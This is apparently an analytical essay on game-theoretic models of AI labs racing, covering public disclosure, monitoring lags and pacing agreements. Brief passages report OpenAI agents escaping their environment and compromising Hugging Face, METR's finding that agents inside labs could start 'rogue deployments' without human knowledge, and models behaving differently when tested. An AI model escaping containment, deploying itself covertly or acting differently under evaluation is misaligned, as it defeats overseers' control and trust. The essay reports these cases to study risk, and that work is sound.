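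Morris, Shin and Tong accepted these conclusions in a reply also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, but pointed out that when r is close to 1, public news must be almost as precise as private information to be better than silence. At r = 0.95, it needs 90% of the precision. They also gave an example in which the public and private signals share some of the same error. In that case, a more accurate announcement can do worse than a less accurate one whose errors are independent. In one version, the average loss is 0.39 with the more accurate announcement, 0.35 with the less accurate one, and 0.50 with silence. This is relevant to labs because those that test their models on similar tasks may well share errors with public benchmarks.

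Svensson's conclusion doesn't apply to AI labs, though he seems to have won the argument about central banks. In the model that he and Morris and Shin use, society is best off when everyone's action matches θ, so accurate news is nearly always good. In the racing game, labs would prefer mutual restraint even when θ is 0.8, but accurate news that θ is 0.8 leads them to race. Morris and Shin's result about harm doesn't apply to labs either, for the same reason. Their finding that people give extra weight to public news does apply, and Svensson doesn't dispute it.

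Public news gets this extra weight only if labs' choices are strategic complements, meaning that racing becomes more attractive as more rivals race. If it becomes less attractive instead, Morris and Shin find that players underuse public news and rely more on what they know privately, because they want to avoid doing what others do. When the two signals are equally precise and this effect is moderately strong, the public signal's share of the weight falls from 50% to 40%. The whole argument is therefore doubtful if a rival's breakthrough mostly discourages labs that are behind.

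### When news keeps arriving

Labs make a series of choices as news arrives. *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007) models players who can repeatedly attack a status quo, such as speculators betting against a currency. The status quo collapses if a large enough share of players attack, but no player knows exactly how large that share must be. Players gain from attacking only if the status quo collapses. One can think of the labs' shared restraint as the status quo and racing as the attack.

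In the first period there is a single equilibrium. If the status quo survives, everyone learns that it wasn't very weak, so no player will attack again unless it expects others to join. From then on, there is always an equilibrium with no further attacks. But when new public information arrives in each period, there are always other equilibria in which bad enough news sets off another attack. This is true however precise private information is, so keeping γ below 2π no longer guarantees a single equilibrium.

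Play alternates between tranquil phases, when no attack is possible, and phases of distress, when a large attack may or may not occur. Public news can move the players from one phase to the other. The strength of the status quo may determine whether it eventually falls, but not when. A failed attack makes a tranquil phase more likely. But if players can also see roughly how large the failed attack was, a new one may become possible immediately.

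This suggests that a disclosure may make a race possible without causing it. After a launch, labs could enter a phase of distress and begin to race months later, or never. This makes it hard to blame a race on any one disclosure, or to conclude that a disclosure was harmless because no race began the following week. It also means that if some labs speed up but the rest hold back, restraint may be less likely to break down for a while. The comparison with speculators is imperfect, since a speculator whose attack fails loses money, while a lab that races alone might well come out ahead.

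### Announcements, leaks and benchmark scores

The equations so far treat information as either public or private. Myatt and Wallace (2008) argue in *On the Sources and Value of Information* that it is never entirely one or the other. They describe each source by its quality (how accurately it reflects the facts) and its clarity (how similarly people read it). A source is more public if its errors are the same for everyone. In their model, a source has more influence if it is more precise or more public.

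| Disclosure | How precise about θ | How public |
|---|---|---|
| Launch of a model that rivals can use | High, once they have tested it | High |
| Claim about an unreleased model | Low, unless outsiders can check its output | High |
| Benchmark score | Moderate, and lower as scores approach the maximum | Very high |
| Leak to a single rival | Possibly high | Low |
| Leak in the press | Uncertain, since readers disagree about whether to believe it | Fairly high |

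These placements are judgments, and individual cases will differ. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported OpenAI's September 2026 disclosure that an unreleased model had produced a proof for one of mathematics' seven Millennium Prize problems. Rivals had no access to the model, but mathematicians can check a proof, so this was much better evidence of ability than a vague claim would have been. It was weaker evidence about θ, because a rival also needs to know whether the method would work for it and at what cost.

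Everyone sees the same benchmark score, but it can be a poor measure of what a model can do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes consistent gaps between what benchmarks suggest AI agents can do and what the agents do reliably on real tasks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that models increasingly recognize tests and behave differently in them, and that a benchmark stops distinguishing between models once many of them score near the maximum. According to Transformer's *Going in blind*, Anthropic stated in February 2026 that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had "saturated all of our current cyber evaluations", so the company could no longer use them to track progress. Public scores are also somewhat out of date, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where rivals can observe internal capabilities only after a lag.

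In *Endogenous Information Acquisition in Coordination Games* (Myatt and Wallace, 2012), players choose which sources to study when studying them takes effort, and they choose the clearest ones even if those aren't very accurate. A headline benchmark score could therefore influence labs more than a careful forty-page evaluation that is more informative about the technology, because each lab can be sure its rivals have seen the score. But influence also depends on precision, so another 95% is unlikely to affect labs' decisions when every leading model already scores at least that on the test.

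Leaks vary the most. An employee who tells one competitor about a successful training run gives it a precise private signal. That competitor may speed up, but it has no reason to think the others will, so the effect is closer to the last column of the worked example than to the 94% next to it. If the press then reports the story, everyone knows that everyone has read it, but some will believe it and others won't. A later confirmation by the lab could cause a bigger reaction than the leak did, although it adds few new facts.

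### When public news favors restraint

The most important objection is that this mechanism works in both directions. If a launch that raises y from 0.5 to 0.7 increases the share of racing labs from 50% to 94%, then public news of a failed method or a serious danger that lowers y to 0.3 reduces it to 6%. If the same news were delivered secretly, 34% would still race. On this view, labs that want to stop together need such news to be public.

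News about AI often gives labs reasons both to race and to hold back. The week OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and announced the proof, Axios reported that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. The month before, OpenAI's agents had escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and OpenAI had paused parts of its frontier development. This is some evidence that alarming events can lead to restraint, but OpenAI was responding to its own accident, and the Axios report doesn't show that any rival slowed down because of it. Meanwhile, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told the public that America couldn't pause because China wouldn't, which gave labs little reason to expect others to hold back.

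The claim that disclosure leads to racing also faces a more general problem. If labs update their beliefs correctly, they can't expect news to raise their estimates of rivals' progress on average. This holds even if companies publicize their successes and hide their failures, because rivals should then treat a long silence as a sign of trouble. Anyone who makes the claim therefore has to explain why news that favors racing would affect labs more than news that favors restraint.

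How worrying disclosure is depends a great deal on how much restraint one thinks the labs are showing now. Suppose θ is 0.5 and the labs are mostly holding back, with y at 0.3. If y rises by 0.2, the share racing increases by 44 percentage points. If y falls by 0.2, the share drops by only about 5 points, because few labs were racing to begin with. Surprises that are equally likely to raise or lower y therefore increase racing on average when labs are holding back, but by the same arithmetic they reduce it when labs are already racing at y = 0.7.

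Labs also coordinate less easily on silence than on a launch. Everyone learns of a launch within hours, but labs don't publicize disappointing training runs. A rival that hears nothing for six months can't tell whether others have noticed the silence or how they interpret it. Each lab may privately lower its estimate of θ, but the threshold is less likely to move without a public event. Labs could create such events by publishing accident reports or announcing failed methods, if they were willing to.

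The payoffs may create a further imbalance. If a disaster would harm every lab, sufficiently reassuring public news about the technology can eliminate the equilibrium where everyone holds back, forcing labs into a race. But everyone racing remains an equilibrium however frightening the news is, just as with private signals. Frightening news can only give labs an occasion to stop together, and each will stop only if it trusts the others to do the same.

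## The case that openness helps labs hold back

A lab can't tell whether a quiet rival has paused or is training its largest model yet. Its rivals can't see what it is doing either, so if it slows down and nobody notices, it loses ground and gets nothing in return. On this view, secrecy intensifies the race, and labs will slow down only if each can see what the others are doing and knows that they can see what it is doing.

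In a coordination game played once, openness only makes labs better informed. A lab that could see its rival clearly would hold back if the rival was holding back and race if it was racing. If the game continues, openness also gives labs more reason to hold back, because a lab can expect its rivals to notice a sprint soon and respond with their own, which would reduce what it gained by sprinting.

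Fudenberg and Koh develop this argument in two papers from 2026. One appeared in September, the same month that Amodei called for slower capability gains in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and other lab leaders supported proposals to slow down together.

### Racing against a safety threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability, A, is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the preparedness of institutions, rises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits can strike at any time, and the hazard stays the same or rises as the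 firm moves further above the threshold.

Until a disaster happens, firm i earns profits at the rate

exp(αA_i − βA_j),

where A_i is its own capability and A_j is its rival's. Its own progress raises its profits at rate α and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both earn more when they advance together. They discount future profits at rate r, and they care about disaster only because it would end those profits. If they also cared about the harm to everyone else, restraint would be easier to sustain.

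Suppose α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 1/2, and the hazard is a constant λ above the safety threshold. Two firms that start level with each other and with the safety threshold can pace, meaning they advance at speed 1/2 without risk. Their profits then grow at rate 0.5, and the discounted total is 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4 per unit of current profit. If both race, profits grow at rate 1 but a disaster may occur, and the total is 1/(2 + λ). Racing together is therefore better for both firms if λ is below 0.5 and worse if it is above.

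| Hazard | In the example | Racing an equilibrium? | Pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Yes | No |
| From there to (1 − g)α | 0.5 to 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | No | Yes |

The lower boundary compares the danger of racing with the extra profit growth that both firms get from it. The upper boundary concerns a leading firm that slows to the speed of safety while its rival keeps racing. The leader loses (1 − g)α in profit growth but avoids the hazard for as long as it stays ahead. If the hazard is larger than that cost, the leader does better by slowing for a while, even if its rival never slows, so both firms racing can't be an equilibrium. When the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, the same boundaries apply to an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth the same.

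Faster safety research lowers both boundaries, because pacing then sacrifices less growth. If g were 0.9 in the example, the boundaries would be 0.1 and 0.2.

Between the boundaries, a lab's best choice depends on what its rival will do next. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 0.9, in which one lab is level with the safety threshold and slightly ahead of its rival. The leader can pace until the rival catches up, which takes 0.2 units of time. If the rival will race regardless, pacing is worth 0.3396 per unit of the leader's current profit and racing immediately is worth 0.3448, so the leader races. If the rival would also pace once it caught up, pacing would be worth about 0.370 to the leader, and it would pace.

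The firms could also support pacing with a threat. Each firm would pace as long as both had always paced, and race forever once either had raced. The threat is credible as long as the hazard never exceeds the upper boundary, and it sustains pacing whenever both firms prefer pacing to racing. But it works only if each firm can see when the other races. In the model so far, each sees the other's capability instantly.

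### How long a sprint can stay hidden

Labs use their newest models internally before releasing them. To capture this, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a model earns profits, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only after a lag, L. A firm that starts sprinting therefore builds a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival sees anything. If the rival then races at the same speed, the lead is permanent. A longer lag makes cheating more attractive because it makes this lead larger.

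With the numbers above and a constant hazard, a firm that starts sprinting while its rival is pacing gets

B(L) = 1/(1.5 + λ) − [1/(1.5 + λ) − 1/(2 + λ)] · exp(−(1.5 + λ)L).

If the lag is close to zero, this is 1/(2 + λ), the same as if both had raced from the start. As the lag grows, it rises toward 1/(1.5 + λ), which is what a firm would earn by racing against a rival that never responded. Pacing is worth 0.4, so it survives only up to the lag at which B(L) reaches 0.4. Solving for this longest lag gives

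L* = −ln[0.8(1 − λ)(2 + λ)] / (1.5 + λ).

| Hazard (λ) | Value of racing together | Longest lag at which pacing survives (L*) | Hidden lead at that lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 0.370 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| 1.0 | 0.333 | No limit | No limit |

Raising the hazard from 0.6 to 0.9 makes the tolerable lag about seven times longer. These hazards are not annual rates. If one unit of time were ten years, the firms would discount profits at 30% a year, and pacing would survive a lag of up to about ten and a half months at a hazard of 6% a year, or about six years at 9%. If every rate were ten times higher, the lags would be ten times shorter.

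Openness matters only when the hazard is between 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, firms won't pace even if they see each other's internal models almost immediately, and at 1 or more, they can keep pacing under any amount of secrecy. Both firms racing is also an equilibrium at every lag, so shorter lags can make it possible for firms to pace together but don't ensure that they will. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for instance by hosting an "embedded evaluator" such as METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities.

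A lab that discovers a rival's sprint also needs enough time to respond. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that have agreed to pause, one of which is six months behind the other. If the follower broke the agreement at the start, it would need 12 months to reach the level at which the leader paused. It would need more than six because it had been learning from the leader's advances, and there is less to learn as the gap closes. But computing power in the model doubles every six months, even during the pause, so after two years of compliance a secret sprint would take only 5.7 months.

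In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 from a mutual pause, 3.2 from a secret advance that the other doesn't answer in time, and 1.0 from an open race. A country that cheats and is caught in time ends up in the open race, so cheating gains it nothing on average if the chance of being caught in time is at least 32% (0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5). The less time there is to respond, the more intensive the monitoring has to be, and neither country will pay more for it than the agreement is worth. With Gan's figures, the agreement becomes unsustainable after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

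Without monitoring, these payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. When the labs chose only once in that game, news of a rival's restraint made no difference. Here openness helps because a rival has time to react to what it learns. But deterrence at that minimum is weak, since a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. Gan also chose the payoffs for illustration, so the figures in months are better evidence of the direction of the effect than of how any real agreement would work.

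### When stopping is final

Pacing requires firms to keep adjusting their speed, whereas in *Racing to Ruin* each firm races until it stops for good. Fudenberg and Koh justify this assumption by noting that a lab that has given up its teams and infrastructure may find it very expensive to restart. The hazard comes from pushing the technology forward, so it disappears once both firms have stopped. Both still earn profits from what they have already built. If only one stops, the danger continues and the rival takes some of the profits of the firm that stopped.

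If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, there is a limit to how far they go. A firm that always believed its rival had just frozen its technology would be as optimistic as possible about its competitive position, and would stop only when the hazard outweighed the growth in profits from its own progress. Real competitors never go further than this frozen-rival bound. At the bound, a firm left racing alone would want to stop, so each firm can stop there and rely on its rival to notice and follow. For example, if a firm's own progress raises its profits at rate 0.5, and the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 40% per unit of time, both firms stop after about 2.3 units, when the hazard reaches 0.5.

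Now suppose a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. Whoever stops first falls behind during that delay and is still exposed to disaster. If the delay is long enough, racing forever is better than stopping first. If each firm then expects its rival to race until the rival sees it stop, neither stops, and disaster is certain eventually.

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a constant hazard of 1, a discount rate of 0.1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25. Per unit of current profit, stopping together is worth 10, racing forever is worth 1.18, and stopping beside a rival that never notices is worth 0.74. Endless racing is an equilibrium if firms take more than 15 units of time, on average, to notice that a rival has stopped. This limit is surprisingly high because the reward for mutual restraint is so large that a small chance of it is enough. With a hazard of 1, disaster arrives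 after one unit on average, so a firm would stop first even if its rival had only a one-in-sixteen chance of noticing before disaster. At a hazard of 0.6, the limit falls to 7 units.

With faster detection, every equilibrium in this example ends with both firms stopping. Each would still prefer to stop second, so they may go past the frozen-rival bound while they wait for each other. The wait is short if detection is fast. With an average delay of 0.1, stopping second is worth about 0.63 more than stopping first, but each firm loses 7.5 per unit of time while both continue. A firm that held out for more than about 0.08 units would lose more than it could gain.

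### When a rival might never stop

So far each firm has known that its rival would stop in the right circumstances. Suppose instead that each firm thinks its rival might never stop, whatever it sees, perhaps because the rival's leaders believe the danger is imaginary. Trust here means the probability each firm assigns to its rival being willing to stop, and Fudenberg and Koh find three zones of trust.

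With low trust, a firm that stops is unlikely to see its rival stop too, so in every equilibrium both race until disaster. With intermediate trust, the firms can stop together at an agreed moment, but neither will stop first, so they may also race forever. With high trust, stopping first is worthwhile if the rival seems likely enough not to. Endless racing is then not certain in any equilibrium, and its maximum probability between two willing firms falls as trust rises. In the same example, with an average delay of 2, trust is intermediate between about 9% and 17%. These percentages are low because disaster is so likely and mutual restraint so valuable.

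One might expect faster detection always to help, but it can make things worse before it makes them better. Suppose that each firm puts the chance that its rival is willing to stop at about 8%. The values below, per unit of current profit, follow from the paper's formulas:

| Average delay | Stop together now | Race until news of the rival's stop | Stop first | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
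| 3.3 | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.18 |
| 1.0 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

Suppose the firms have agreed to stop today. With a delay of 3.3, a firm that keeps racing until it has proof that the other has stopped takes on too much extra danger, so it does better to stop as agreed. With a delay of 1, proof arrives sooner, and the firm does better to wait for it. But if both firms wait, neither stops, and the agreement fails. Neither will stop first, because that is still worth less than racing forever. The shorter delay therefore leaves the firms better informed, but every equilibrium now ends in disaster.

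With a delay of 0.5, a willing rival would respond so quickly that stopping first beats racing forever. One firm can then stop first and the other follow. The outcome changes at delays of about 2.3 and 0.56, so any improvement that leaves the delay between those values eliminates the early stop without making it worthwhile to stop first.

This recovery is only partial. At a delay of 0.5, there may still be equilibria in which two willing firms race forever with a probability of up to 90%. Even instant detection lowers that maximum only to 30%. There are also equilibria in which a willing leader and follower both certainly stop, but the firms are not guaranteed to reach one.

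With the numbers above, faster detection does this damage only if trust is between about 7% and 12%. At a hazard of 0.6 instead of 1, the damage occurs between 34% and 42%, a less extreme range. Labs that trust each other more than this go straight from the intermediate zone to the high one as detection improves. But the result suggests that for labs that barely trust each other, partial transparency could be worse than either secrecy or full transparency.

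### What labs let others see

In these models, news about a rival's pace, or about whether it has stopped, helps labs hold back. Most announcements by labs report progress instead. This distinction doesn't matter in the pacing model, where capability is the sum of past speeds, so a rival that is further ahead than expected must have sprinted. In reality, the rival may have had a good idea. If labs raced forever after any apparent departure from the arrangement, one lucky breakthrough could end it even though nobody had broken it. Labs could instead let the leader wait while the others catch up, as in the main pacing equilibrium, but the leader will wait only if it isn't too far above the safety threshold.

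Rivals also learn from news of progress how easy the next advance may be. The models leave this out because they assume firms already know how profitable and how dangerous greater capability will be. The argument that public news tips labs into racing depends on this kind of learning, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to. A benchmark score could show both that a rival is keeping to an agreed pace and that racing would be more profitable than anyone had thought.

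Labs may find it hard to disclose their progress without also revealing technical details that help rivals. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information "could accelerate other AI developers". METR was still free to publish its main conclusions about risk, so an outside evaluator can convey a verdict without the technical details, but rivals then have to trust the evaluator. Gan cites a similar argument from arms control, that the transparency needed to prove compliance can threaten security, but leaves this risk out of the model.

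Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). The finding came less than two months after Amodei called for a slowdown. Openness can reassure rivals only if it shows them restraint, and if the labs had been holding back, this kind of finding would have led the others to speed up.

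A lab's own reports may reassure rivals even less. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A competitor that relied on Anthropic's published account could have underestimated Anthropic's progress.

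Some labs have taken steps toward what Fudenberg and Koh recommend. In September, Nolan (2026) reported one such step in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. Amodei's follow-up essay also proposes embedded evaluators with access like that of employees, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. If only one lab lets evaluators in, the benefits are limited. That lab has less reason to cheat, because its sprints would quickly come to light, but a secretive rival is as free to cheat as before. Openness does help a lab that wants to stop first, because others will notice sooner that it has stopped, though they may also be more tempted to wait for it to do so.

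Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models and information about trends in its pace of progress. This is close to the monitoring that the lag model requires, but rivals could learn much less from the published report. METR tried not to invite comparisons of the companies' capabilities, and any company could leave without METR announcing it, so the others might not have known if a lab that planned to sprint had withdrawn.

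The same assessment casts doubt on the lag model's assumption that internal models create no risk until release. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. If hidden models are dangerous too, cheating is probably less attractive than in the lag model, because a lab takes on the risk before it earns anything. But the public would then face a danger it couldn't see.

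### More rivals, and less agreement about the danger

Both of Fudenberg and Koh's papers assume two firms with identical payoffs, but several labs are at the frontier, with others close behind. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Even if two leading labs could see each other's capabilities perfectly, they would still have to worry about the other labs.

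When every lab can see immediately that another has stopped, the frozen-rival argument extends to any number of labs, because each one that stops can count on the rest to follow. But if a lab is unsure whether each rival would stop, its confidence that all of them would falls as the number of rivals grows. For example, a lab that is 90% sure that each of four rivals would stop is only 66% sure that all four would, assuming the probabilities are independent.

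A wide gap between rivals can make monitoring easier because it gives the leader more time to respond to a secret sprint. In Gan's example, a follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

The assumption that everyone knows the hazard and agrees on it may matter most. In the pacing example, a lab that puts the hazard at 0.8 would pace alongside a rival it could see, while a lab that puts it at 0.4 would race regardless of what it saw. If these two labs could see each other's work, the cautious one would learn that its rival did not intend to slow down. They would need to share evidence about the danger and roughly agree on it before information about each other's pace could help them hold back.

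## The case that disclosure makes little difference

An announcement can't tip a lab into racing if the lab would race, or hold back, whatever it learned about its rivals. People who doubt that disclosure matters tend to assume one of these two cases. Some think racing is each lab's best move no matter what the others do. Others think racing isn't in any lab's interest once it counts the danger, and that labs race because they misjudge their own situation. Another reason for doubt is that rivals may already know most of what a lab announces.

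### If racing is always the best reply

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the American policy research organization RAND, models two countries that each choose either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. One of them will develop AGI first. The winner gets A and the other gets B, which is smaller. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the other's chance is x, which is below 50%. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the risk of catastrophe.

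These are one country's expected payoffs, with numbers for A = 100, B = 20, x = 0.3 and c = 4:

| | Rival keeps baseline pace | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep baseline pace** | (A + B)/2 = 60 | xA + (1 − x)B − c = 40 |
| **Accelerate** | (1 − x)A + xB − c = 72 | (A + B)/2 − c = 56 |

The country gains 12 by accelerating if its rival doesn't accelerate and 16 if the rival does. So, as in the earlier 5% table, news of the rival's plans can't change the country's choice. Making the news public doesn't change it either, because publicity works by changing what players expect of each other.

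The game is a prisoner's dilemma as long as (0.5 − x)(A − B), the expected reward for accelerating alone, is larger than c. In the example this reward is 16. News that AGI is more valuable than anyone thought would only give both countries more reason to accelerate, which they have already chosen to do. If c rises above 16, the game becomes a coordination game. But keeping the baseline pace is never the best reply to a rival that accelerates, whatever the value of c, because the rival has already imposed that cost on both countries.

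This conclusion depends on the countries choosing only once. Abraham and colleagues also model a game in which the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives, and each threatens to accelerate forever if the other ever does. If we ignore what they earn along the way, the threat keeps both at the baseline pace when the chance of AGI arriving in a given round is below c divided by the reward for speeding up alone, which in the example is 4/16, or 25%. An announcement that convinced both countries that AGI was much closer could raise their estimate of that chance above 25% and end their restraint, even though the one-round game is a dilemma. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who doubts that such threats would work near the end of the race, because breaking out of an agreement would be too easy and the advantage too large.

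### A danger that cancels out

In the RAND model, accelerating is worthwhile on balance if the rival holds back. Firms might also race when they expect it to leave them worse off. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, the industry puts more of the pool into speed, and AGI is more likely to bring catastrophe when it arrives. Above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that a firm that stays out would suffer the catastrophe anyway, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

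*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) applies similar logic to two players who could each deploy AGI first. Suppose that deploying costs 10, the prize is worth 30, and the system has an 80% chance of being safe. If it isn't safe, both players lose 100. Deploying first is then worth 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 100 − 10 = −6, and letting the rival deploy is worth −20. If the disaster were ten times worse, these values would be −186 and −200. Deploying first is better by 14 either way, so the size of the disaster cancels out. Tan concludes that a greater catastrophe doesn't deter the race and that "warning shots", meaning disasters that fall short of the worst, won't either.

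That seems too strong. Tan assumes that if one player waits, the other will deploy. If the rival would also wait, waiting would be worth 0, which is better than −6. The probability of disaster also still matters, even though its size cancels out, because an unsafe system brings no prize. In this example, a player who put the chance of disaster above two-thirds would rather let the rival go first. So a warning shot could still matter if it showed that failure was much more likely than labs had believed.

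In one case in Tan's model, news of danger even makes things worse. If a lab thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe but a rival's has only a 70% chance, the lab's advantage from going first rises from 14 to 24, or to 114 if the disaster is ten times worse. A lab that sees itself as the responsible one could therefore react to news of a rival's carelessness by deploying a system it would otherwise have held back.

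In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, if one firm credibly commits to slowing down, the others slow down too. The firms choose how fast to go as well as whether to race, so news about a rival could change the speed of a race that it couldn't start or stop. Disclosure would make no difference at all only if labs were already going as fast as they can.

Such news may also matter only if it is about a particular firm. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), players choose how far to loosen their safety restrictions, and the loosest choice sets the danger for everyone. Maximum recklessness by all is always an equilibrium. Whether a safer one also exists depends only on the player who values winning most, so learning that three rivals are cautious doesn't help if the fourth isn't. Polborn finds that additional competitors reduce recklessness, whereas the later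 paper with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda finds that they increase the risk. Such results therefore depend on how the contest is modelled.

### If racing is a mistake

Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, agrees that labs are racing but denies that this shows racing is in their interest. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) compares the labs to cities that each hurry to drag a wooden horse through their own gates before their enemies do. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers, so a city has little reason to want the biggest horse just because other cities are pulling theirs in.

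On this view, labs need a better understanding of the danger, and keeping rivals' progress quiet wouldn't provide it. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, points out that the world coordinates without a treaty on not eating sand, because people can see that it is bad for them. If building a certain kind of AI is bad for whoever builds it, spreading good information could be enough to stop everyone except people who are irrational or have unusual values. She also lists valuable technologies that countries have held back out of caution, such as human cloning and nuclear energy. None of these offered rewards as large as those AI companies expect, though, so they are limited evidence about what labs would do.

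Grace illustrates the argument with a game in which the outcome depends on the chance of disaster. Building AI costs 1. A player who builds alone and avoids disaster takes 10 from the other, and if disaster strikes, both lose 10. If both build and avoid disaster, neither takes anything. Her example uses a 50% chance of disaster. The same rules give these payoffs at other levels:

| Chance of disaster | Race while rival holds back | Both hold back | Both race | Hold back while rival races | Type of game |
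|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 0 | −3 | −10 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 50% | −1 | 0 | −6 | −10 | Coordination game |
| 95% | −10 | 0 | −10.5 | −10 | Restraint is always best |

The dilemma becomes a coordination game at 45%. At 90%, restraint becomes the best choice whatever the rival does. (Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model has a similar sequence as the hazard rises.) News about the rival's plans can change a player's choice at only one of the three levels in the table, 50%.

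In this game, the region where restraint is always best would disappear if building were free, as it was in the earlier 5% and 20% tables. Making the disaster worse doesn't create such a region. With the chance of disaster fixed at 20%, a loss greater than 35 turns the dilemma into a coordination game, but because of Tan's cancellation, racing remains better by 7 against a racing rival however large the loss is.

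Restraint is a better strategy if it reduces the danger from the rival. In another of Grace's models, the rival puts everything into speed, and unsafe AGI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The player's best choice is still to put everything into safety, even though it then has no chance of winning. Its safety research is half as useful to the rival as to itself, which makes the rival's AI considerably safer. This result depends on rivals using the research.

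*Against racing to AGI* adds that racing undermines the safety work that is supposed to make the race survivable. Much of that work tests whether existing methods can still control a system, and these tests are much less useful if the lab won't slow down after a bad result.

### How bad a disaster would have to be

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) shows how the size of the disaster could still matter. Two states each decide whether to race toward superintelligence or pause. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused. Suppose the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and technological uncertainty (σ in the paper) is 0.1. A state that pauses while its rival races still has an 18% chance of winning. Pausing therefore reduces the chance of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%, and this small reduction is worth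 more when the catastrophe would be worse.

With these settings, the paper's formulas imply that both states will race if the catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a coordination game. Above 8.9, each does best to pause even if the other races. When one state is well ahead, it can also happen that the leader pauses and the laggard races.

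These boundaries depend heavily on the assumed value of σ, which determines how much a difference in capability, or the extra speed from racing, affects who wins. If σ is 0.2 instead of 0.1, they fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. Two states that thought a catastrophe exactly as bad as a safe win is good could then both hold back, whereas they would both race if σ were 0.1. Roussel and colleagues interpret a low σ as confidence that superintelligence is possible. On that interpretation, a breakthrough that removed doubts about feasibility could make a race more likely.

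Roussel and colleagues argue that states are taking the danger more seriously, citing opinion polls, statements by experts and the AI safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. But they concede that there currently seems to be limited room for a moratorium, and two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Worry about AI is only weak evidence about payoffs, because a government can fear a catastrophe and still believe that its rival's victory would be worse.

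The argument that racing is a mistake implies that news about a rival's progress should matter less to labs than evidence about danger, which can change the strategic situation they face. Labs hold much of that evidence, so the argument doesn't really imply that disclosure is unimportant.

### What rivals know before an announcement

Labs in a coordination game might still not react to an announcement, because they already knew what it disclosed. Staff who change employers take knowledge with them. According to Keenable's *Meta's 2025 raid on OpenAI gave way to a 2026 scramble*, the prominent researchers Noam Shazeer and John Jumper left Google DeepMind within a day of each other in June 2026, Shazeer for OpenAI and Jumper for Anthropic. RAND warns that insights about algorithms are harder to protect than a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), because they can leak through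 a conversation or a visible screen. Labs also share some suppliers, and a large order for chips or training data might reveal a rival's plans, though this is more a plausible channel than a documented one.

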